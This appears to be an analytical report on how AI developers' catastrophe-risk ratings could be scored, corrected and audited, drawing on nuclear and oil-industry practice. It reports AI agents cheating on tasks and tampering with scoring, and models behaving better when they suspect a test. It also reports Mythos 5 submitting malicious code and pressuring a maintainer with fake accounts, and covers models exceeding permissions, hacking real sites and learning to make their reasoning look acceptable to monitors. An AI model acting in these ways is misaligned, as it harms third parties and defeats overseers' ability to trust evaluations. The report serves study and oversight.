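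A benchmark can't show whether a filter is running on real traffic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests in tests, but 2 percent of such requests never reach it. The true miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3 percent, which is three times the tested rate. Contractors may be unlikely attackers, but an auditor would still need to check both how well the filter works and how much traffic it covers.

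### How often do agents break the rules?

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a different risk because they may do things nobody authorised. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

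In Anthropic's formula for misalignment, this bears on the probability that a model misbehaves. It bears much less on the harm, since deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than sabotaging a laboratory.

The rate also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating was 33.0 percent with ordinary instructions and 8.5 percent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when instructed not to. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier US government audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from a similar set of exercises. Different models and tasks may explain part of the gap, but a developer that chose its own instructions and auditor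 could probably report a much lower rate than its competitors.

### When the model suspects a test

Models often identify a task as a possible test, and some then behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to elicit cheating, on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

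Anthropic examines its models' internal states for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored them. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the scores indicated that this awareness had affected a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

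In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test was for did. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

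More testing can't fix this problem. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of tests but only 20 percent of real tasks, its rates are:

- in tests, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9 percent
- in real use, 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2 percent

Running a hundred times as many tests would measure the 1.9 percent more precisely but would not correct the developer's error about the 8.2 percent. Similarly, 3,000 clean test runs support an upper bound of 0.1 percent on real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

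Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in real use. This should work for behaviour common enough to measure in real use. For the rare, severe behaviour that matters most in a catastrophe estimate, there may be no real cases to compare with the tests.

### What nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Reactor cores very rarely melt, so nuclear regulators also have to estimate the risk of a meltdown with almost no examples. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage but didn't. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. If a pump fails, for instance, they estimate the chance that the remaining equipment would have failed too.

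A precursor is generally an event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from US nuclear plants in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth. In one of the ten, a reactor at South Texas lost its outside power supply in July, with about a four-in-a-million chance of core damage.

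A regulator can test parts of a risk model against precursors, such as losses of outside power, without waiting for a meltdown. Suppose a model predicts that a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years and that each loss has a 1-in-5,000 chance of damaging the core. The predicted risk from this route is then one in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the model is right, the regulator should see about 50 losses of power over 1,000 reactor-years. If it sees 150, the model has understated the risk from this route by a factor of three, provided that the 1-in-5,000 figure is right.

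Counting precursors can mislead because some carry far more risk than others. Hunter found 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme, but two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The method also relies on a model of the plant to estimate the chance of core damage, so if the model omits a route to a meltdown, the analysis of the precursor omits it too.

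### Counting near misses in AI

AI has now had near misses too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described how models acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests, and these can be expressed as a rate. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000. Even if the runs were independent, three events give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. This rate is evidence about another link, how often a model with unintended access attacks a real system, but not about how often such an attack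 would lead to a catastrophe.

Nuclear analysts use detailed plant models to estimate how likely a near miss was to end in disaster. AI researchers have no accepted equivalent, so they can count near misses but can't tell whether a given one had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending in disaster. This is a serious gap, because two events dominate the nuclear record.

The counts are unreliable too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its three intrusions only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Public databases don't solve the problem, because they combine actual events with news about possible ones. The OECD's monitor of "incidents" and "hazards", for example, includes *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry about the company's assessment of its own risks in its August Risk Report. A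 rise in such a count could mean that AI had become more dangerous or that companies had become more open.

Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers can rerun a near miss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. Researchers can use repeated runs like these to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, instead of relying on a single event. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in such a test deserves less weight, since the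 model may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

The nuclear method has a deeper limitation when the danger comes from someone who adapts. Nobody times a pump failure to coincide with repairs to the backup generator, but an attacker can choose the moment when safeguards are weakest. Suppose three barriers each stop nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. An attacker who can work on each barrier separately, with 20 independent tries at each, has about a 68 percent chance. Past failures at random moments would not predict this attacker's success, and a published near miss might help the attacker choose a target.

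A capable misaligned model could distort the record in the opposite direction. If it misbehaved only when it expected to succeed, it would produce few near misses before a serious attack. Anthropic argues that its current models probably lack the covert abilities this would require. But near misses can't be the main test of that claim, because there would be few of them whether the model was safe or was waiting until it could succeed.

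### How good are forecasts about AI?

A developer could also show whether its judgement is sound by forecasting events whose outcomes will be known within months. For example, it might give a 10 percent chance that outside testers will get past its biological safeguards in more than 5 percent of attempts by the end of March. Over many such forecasts, about a tenth of the events it gives a 10 percent chance should happen.

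The evidence on past forecasts of AI progress is discouraging. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. The forecasters underestimated progress, and did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). These contests had only a few questions, and a single surprise about the pace of progress could have made most of the answers wrong. They also concerned capability, and an expert who expects too little progress may still overestimate the harm from a given capability, so the results don't prove that experts' risk estimates are too low.

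Nobody has a track record on the most consequential predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level general ability, would arrive only once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be scored until it happens. It cites a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' answers were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People who are well calibrated on precise short-term questions may also be badly calibrated on vague long-term ones. AI researchers usually lack practice in forecasting, skilled forecasters usually lack knowledge of the technology, and there is no empirical basis for deciding whose estimates deserve more weight.

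Scoring short-term forecasts takes a large but feasible number of questions. Suppose a developer gives 300 independent events a 1 percent chance each. About three should happen, but if the true chance is 4 percent, about 12 will. A regulator that investigated whenever eight or more happened would catch the overconfident developer about nine times in ten and wrongly suspect a well-calibrated one about once in a hundred. For comparison, exposing a much cruder bias took data from 32 Norwegian oilfields.

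AI can now do much of the work of writing and resolving forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI agents resolved 1,499 AI-generated questions. They answered yes to 436 and no to 1,058, and annulled five. A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and found four errors. The experiment tests whether large-scale scoring is practical, but it doesn't test whether developers are well calibrated, because the questions were not about AI risk.

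Four errors in 100 would be tolerable for most questions but not for rare events. One of the four was a "yes" that should have been "no". At that rate, 300 forecasts of 1 percent events would produce about three false events in addition to the three real ones, and a careful developer would appear to have had twice as many events as it did. A person would need to check every reported event, which is feasible when there are only a handful.

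### Which numbers could earn a track record?

Company C calculated its cyber estimate by multiplying 200 attempts a year by a 1-in-10 chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and a 1-in-10,000 chance that an attempt that gets past them causes a catastrophe. The regulator prescribed the 200, so it doesn't measure anything about Company C. Outside testers could score the company's 1-in-10 figure every month, but the 1-in-10,000 figure would remain a judgement. If testing narrowed the safeguards figure to between 8 and 12 percent, but the 1-in-10,000 figure could be ten times too high or too low, Company C's risk would still lie anywhere between 0.016 and 2.4 percent a year.

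The same division runs through the other dangers:

| Part of the estimate | How to score it | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failures | Repeated outside tests, plus checks on how much traffic the filters cover | Whether skilled attackers would do better than the testers |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Standard tests, compared with behaviour in real use | Whether rare, severe misbehaviour follows the same pattern |
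| Near misses | Forecasts of how many will occur per million runs | How close each one came to catastrophe |
| New capabilities | Forecasts that resolve within months | How much a capability would help a real attacker |
| Catastrophe itself | None within a useful period | Nearly everything, including routes to harm that nobody has listed |

If a developer repeatedly reported a safeguard failure rate of 1 percent and testers found 5 percent, readers would have good reason to distrust its other numbers. Accurate component forecasts would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a developer that can predict next month's test results may not be able to predict an event with no precedent. A developer should therefore publish the components that have been scored against outcomes separately from the judgements it multiplies them by, and name the people who made those judgements.

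## When should a developer restate an earlier risk assessment?

A developer that reported a 1 percent failure rate for a safeguard and then learns that testers found 5 percent should publish a new figure. It must also decide whether to correct the old one, which may have been right for its date if the safeguard has weakened since. But if the developer tested the wrong version of the safeguard, the old figure was wrong from the start, and anyone who relied on it should know.

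### Four causes of a changed figure

| Cause | Example | What to do with the old figure |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A better test shows that a model has a capability that earlier tests couldn't rule out | Leave it |
| Changed model or safeguard | The developer releases a more capable model | Leave it |
| Changed definition | The developer starts counting serious injuries as well as deaths | Recalculate it under the new definition |
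| Error in the earlier report | The developer overlooked a product that had no filters | Correct it |

Only an error calls for a restatement, which is a formal correction of a figure that was wrong when it came out.

Errors are easy to confuse with new evidence, because either way the company learns something it didn't know before. Under US accounting rules, errors include overlooking or misusing facts that existed when the company prepared its accounts, while a change of estimate results from new information. An oil company that drills a disappointing well has new evidence, but one that forgot its licence expires in 2030 made an error, even if nobody noticed for years.

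For AI, a workable test is whether a careful assessor would have reached the same figure using what the developer knew or could easily have checked. What counts as easy is debatable, since no developer can read every conversation with its models, but a developer should be able to check whether its own safeguards are switched on.

### How oil companies explain a change in reserves

US accounting standards require oil and gas companies to publish a reconciliation each year, a table that explains by cause how proved reserves changed between the start and end of the year. Here is an invented example:

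| | Million barrels |
|---|---|
| Proved reserves at start of year | 100 |
| Revisions of previous estimates | −11 |
| Improved recovery, such as injecting water to push out more oil | +1 |
| Extensions and discoveries | +6 |
| Purchases of reserves | +4 |
| Sales of reserves | −2 |
| Production | −8 |
| Proved reserves at end of year | 90 |

The company's reserves fell from 100 million to 90 million barrels mainly because it lowered its estimates of oil it had already reported. It produced 8 million barrels and added 7 million through discoveries, extensions and better recovery. Someone who saw only the two totals might think it had failed to replace what it pumped.

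The table's weak point is the revisions line, which combines new drilling results with the effect of changed prices. A company could also hide an old mistake there. If the 11 million barrels had never qualified as proved, this year's table would still add up, but last year's total should have been 89 million rather than 100 million. Investors would learn of the mistake only if the company also corrected last year's figure.

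### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report corrected an error of this kind about the 133 million contractor exchanges that ran without biological-weapons filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The exchanges took place on the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people could talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the log of what they flagged. Finding the missing warnings required going back to the raw transcripts.

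In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has now raised that rating to "low", explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The change corrects an error rather than responding to new evidence, because the filters were already off in February and Anthropic controlled the setting.

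Anthropic had one of its models search every message people had sent through the platforms for signs of harm. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

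The correction was still justified, because a risk rating should describe the danger on a given date, whether or not anyone took advantage of it. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors and so reached the unfiltered models.

Anthropic also rated this danger "low" in August. The two reports as first published show a one-step increase, but once corrected, the ratings are the same. The risk may still have changed, because Anthropic had closed the gap, its models had become more capable, and the discovery had made it think "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. A one-word rating is too coarse to show whether these effects cancelled out.

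The correction was also slow to appear and easy to miss. The gap ended in April, but Anthropic did not publish the new rating until 14 August. Mowshowitz found it in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document, and most news coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, but generally lets it wait until the next Risk Report, which can be six months away. The policy requires earlier updates only for certain new models, not for errors in old reports. By contrast, a US listed company that concludes investors should no longer rely on its past accounts must generally announce this within four business days.

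### Why did the misalignment rating rise?

The change in Anthropic's misalignment rating is harder to classify. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) first rated the risk in October 2025, as "very low, but not fully negligible". February's rating was almost the same. The rating rose slightly in April, clearly because the model had changed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than its predecessors and said people used it more autonomously.

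| Date | Rating | Likely causes of change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | — |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | — |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | More capable model |
| August 2026 | Low | New evidence, more capable models, broader category |

An incident that makes a company less sure of its safeguards is evidence, even if the company doesn't yet know how much the risk has risen. The Next Web, by contrast, concluded that August's increase, which followed the incidents in cybersecurity tests, reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence.

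According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report, and senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Raising it seems right, because otherwise the more reassuring rating would have stayed in place during the investigation.

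Part of the increase may be a correction to February's report. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic what period its own search for intrusions had covered and whether the three it found were the only ones. The dates matter because February's report would have left out any intrusion that had already happened.

Anthropic also disclosed a recurring fault in its training. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic reads this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the system that scores answers during training can also see the reasoning, a model may learn to make its reasoning look acceptable. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that the scoring system could see the reasoning in 0.2 percent of the training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 percent of those for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all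 such leaks, then found more. Anthropic doesn't say how much of August's increase reflects old faults like this one and how much reflects new dangers.

### When the threshold moves

In May, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's categories, reproduces the old wording, which covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

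This is a change of definition, which Anthropic said it made "to better track the threat model of concern". It had earlier pointed out that the old wording, read literally, would already cover many models.

Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold in August under the old wording. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. By August it thought its models might give significant help to the relevant groups, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Someone who checked only whether the models had crossed the threshold would have found "no" in both reports and missed the change in what the models could do.

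Another part of the definition became broader. February's report covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold therefore covers more weapons but requires more of the model.

Mowshowitz accepts substitution of expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would allow some loosening, since nobody would write strict rules they could never relax, but he thinks developers should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. His concern is reasonable even if Anthropic's new wording is better, because the company that writes the threshold also decides whether its models have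 crossed it.

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation when it revised its threshold for automated AI research in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but continues at its usual pace with them. The tools have then doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic decided that this should not cross the threshold, because the trend might just be continuing and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. Readers can dispute that reasoning. The single clause about novel weapons offers them little reasoning to examine, and is about as informative as Shell's one-sentence notice in 1998 that it had refined its estimation methods.

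### Errors that don't change the rating

Some errors need a correction but not a new rating. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Correcting that might change "none out of 16" to "none out of 15", which hardly matters, especially as METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR expected Anthropic to update the report, and published an updated version of its own review beside the original, with an appendix listing the differences.

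Anthropic's April update also has a public changelog. Three days after publication, the company recorded that it had changed one passage to make clear that testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic called this a clarification, but people who read the first version may have thought the test was broader than it was. The changelog gives the date and the section, but not the old wording or whether the change affects the risk rating.

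### Have other developers corrected their assessments?

No other developer appears to have restated a published risk rating. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures. One reason may be that most developers publish decisions about thresholds rather than ratings. For OpenAI, the equivalent of a restatement would be to announce that a model it had placed below the High level had in fact reached it.

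OpenAI added information about safeguards to the GPT-5.5 system card the day after publishing it, according to a dated note on the card shown by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks edits to companies' policy pages. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company had disclosed the incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Incident disclosures are valuable, but a restatement would also identify any earlier assessment that the incidents had shown to be wrong.

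Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a blog post about its model Astra, withdrew it, and then republished it with different evaluation results that seemed to favour the model. OpenAI said the withdrawal was unrelated to those results but would not disclose the reason. When a company changes results without explanation, readers can't tell whether it fixed a mistake, ran a new test or changed its method. These results were not risk ratings, but unexplained changes to risk ratings would create the same problem.

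### A reconciliation for AI risk

Suppose a developer put its yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.20 percent last year and puts it at 0.45 percent now. A table like the oil companies' could explain the increase:

| | Change, percentage points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's published figure | | 0.20% |
| Broader definition of catastrophe | +0.05 | 0.25% |
| Error: last year's report left out an unfiltered product | +0.10 | 0.35% |
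| More capable model | +0.15 | 0.50% |
| New safeguard | −0.05 | 0.45% |
| This year's figure | | 0.45% |

The published figure has more than doubled. But with today's definition and no error, the developer would have reported 0.35 percent last year. On that basis, the risk has risen by 0.10 percentage points, or about 29 percent. New evidence would have its own row, but there was none this year.

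The table also helps readers judge the developer's reliability and decide how much to trust the new figure of 0.45 percent. If the error also lowered the estimate by 0.10 percentage points under the old definition, last year's figure should have been 0.30 percent, so the developer understated its risk by a third.

If the developer published only a band, such as 0.1 to 1 percent, both years' figures would fall inside it and the report would show no change. The developer could then correct its error without anyone noticing, so it should publish the reconciliation even when the band stays the same.

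The amounts in the rows can depend on the order of calculation. Suppose the risk starts at 0.20 percent, a new model doubles it and a new safeguard halves it. If the developer counts the model first, the model adds 0.20 percentage points and the safeguard removes 0.20. If it counts the safeguard first, the safeguard removes 0.10 and the model adds 0.10. The final figure is 0.20 percent either way, but the safeguard appears to remove twice as much risk if the developer counts the model first. A common standard should therefore fix the order. Counting changes in definitions and corrections of errors first helps because it produces a corrected figure for last year, like the 0.35 percent in the table.

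A developer would also be tempted to move the 0.10 points from "error" to "new evidence". The total would stay the same, but the developer's oversight would look like a response to new information. An auditor would need dated records of what the developer knew to catch this.

### Penalties can discourage corrections

Penalties for misstatement encourage a company to get its figures right, but also to keep quiet once it finds a mistake. Suppose disclosing an error would cost a developer $10 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will find the error if the developer says nothing. A developer that cared only about expected cost would stay silent unless the penalty for concealment was more than $100 million. If disclosure cost only $1 million, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

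The chance of discovery could be much lower than 10 percent. Anthropic could not tell from its own logs what its missing filters would have caught, so an outsider would have had very little evidence. Penalties may also discourage developers from looking for errors, since a developer that never searches its old transcripts will find fewer mistakes to report.

Publicity can have a similar effect to fines. Anthropic's disclosures led to headlines about bioweapon filters and questions from Congress, while a competitor with the same gap could have avoided both by saying nothing. But the August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

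Regulators could protect companies that correct themselves promptly. In US aviation, for example, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for an honest error if the developer reported it within, say, 30 days of finding it.

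A developer could abuse this protection by publishing an optimistic rating, releasing its model, and correcting the rating once the model was earning money. The protection should therefore not cover cases in which staff had warned that the rating was wrong, as Shell's staff had about its reserves. It should probably also end after repeated failures of the same kind. For example, Anthropic found this summer that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, partly because its filters had been faulty for several model generations.

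Mandatory changelogs would take less work. For each change, a developer would have to give the old and new wording, the cause and the effect on its rating. This would address silent edits and vague "clarifications", but not errors the developer has never admitted.

If developers reported under both the old and new definitions for one cycle, they would be less tempted to reword a threshold at a convenient moment. For novel weapons, Anthropic would have had to report in August whether its models met the old threshold as well as the new one. The main drawback is the extra work. Sometimes the old test will also have stopped being useful because every new model passes it. The developer could then at least give its best judgement and explain why it had no better evidence.

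Developers could adopt changelogs and double reporting now without anyone's permission, but protection from penalties would have to come from whoever can impose them.

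## Who is qualified to check an AI developer's risk assessment?

An auditor could catch a developer that passes off an old mistake as new evidence, but only with access to internal records and the expertise to judge them. In Canada, an oil company's evaluator has that access and can lose a licence for careless work. Nobody licenses people to check AI risk assessments, and those who do it mostly work on terms they negotiate with the developer. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is among the most detailed such checks so far.

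### What Anthropic showed METR

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one of the four dangers that Anthropic rated. The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement containing its internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from the staff survey behind the "very low" rating. METR could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also drew on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

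Some of this evidence was second-hand. For example, METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey participants, not the messages themselves. In a 2025 review, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them. The outside engineers at Clayton Williams similarly relied on the company's data.

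Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was a pilot, could veto its publication, but it did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, so the rating depended mainly on the survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50 percent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous.

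The result was not unanimous at first, because five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

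The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted, from its own experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model posed little risk by this route if it could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, but did not argue that AI research would be automated first.

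METR graded Anthropic's reasoning and its claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

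METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

An auditor who checks only the conclusions of risk assessments can miss that a developer has tested nothing. Suppose nine in ten new models pose a very low risk. A developer that wrote "very low" every time without testing would be right 90 percent of the time and would have an excellent record until a dangerous model arrived. An auditor who checked the argument would object to the first report. Checking the argument matters more for AI than for oil, where production eventually exposes bad estimates.

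METR's outside evidence also came too late to justify the original rating. Months of harmless use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. METR finished its review on 27 April, after Anthropic had introduced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

METR's grading scale partly mixes its judgment of the argument with its judgment of the conclusion. It reserves its worst grade, "critical", for flaws that make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. The outside evidence therefore improved the grade for Anthropic's reasoning as well as METR's view of the risk. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical. A common audit standard would do better to grade the argument on what the developer knew at the time, and the conclusion on everything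 known since.

METR suggested easy fixes: a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1 percent, more participants, neutral wording, and other indicators of progress, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

### When does Anthropic need an outside reviewer?

Anthropic's policy did not require this review. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the February 2026 version required external review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic had a "highly capable" model and judged that it had significantly redacted the report. A highly capable model was one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields important to international security. The reviewer would assess whether the redactions materially changed the conclusions. A badly argued report with no redactions would not need a reviewer. A third party also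 checks each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, but a company can follow its procedures and still reach the wrong rating.

Anthropic argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them. They thought Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" until then.

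On 29 April, two days after METR finished, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers should have expertise in AI safety, an incentive to be honest and no major conflicts of interest. Anthropic promises them a version of the report with few or no redactions.

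The Next Web noted that the Trust did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time. The August report seemed worth reviewing because of the overlooked filters and the reworded threshold for novel weapons. METR's review took more than seven weeks, so waiting for one could have delayed the report, but the reviewer could have published afterwards, as METR did in the spring.

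A power to request a review is also awkward to use, because a request may look like an accusation. Canada avoids this problem by requiring oil companies to get an independent evaluation every year, whether or not anyone distrusts their figures.

Outsiders can also write their own risk assessment instead of reviewing the developer's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies could deliberately cause harm, and gave each company a private report. The companies approved which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to METR. This let METR examine four developers in the same way over the same month, but it did not test whether any developer's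 own published rating was justified.

### Auditors by 31 December

Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

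- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

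The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published several after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
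| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Under the accord, the auditors will check whether the controls work, which is narrower than checking whether a risk rating is justified. An auditor could confirm that every biological-weapons filter on a company's list works and still miss a product the company forgot to list, as Anthropic forgot its human feedback platforms. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, sounds broader. It says the team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", but doesn't explain what that involves.

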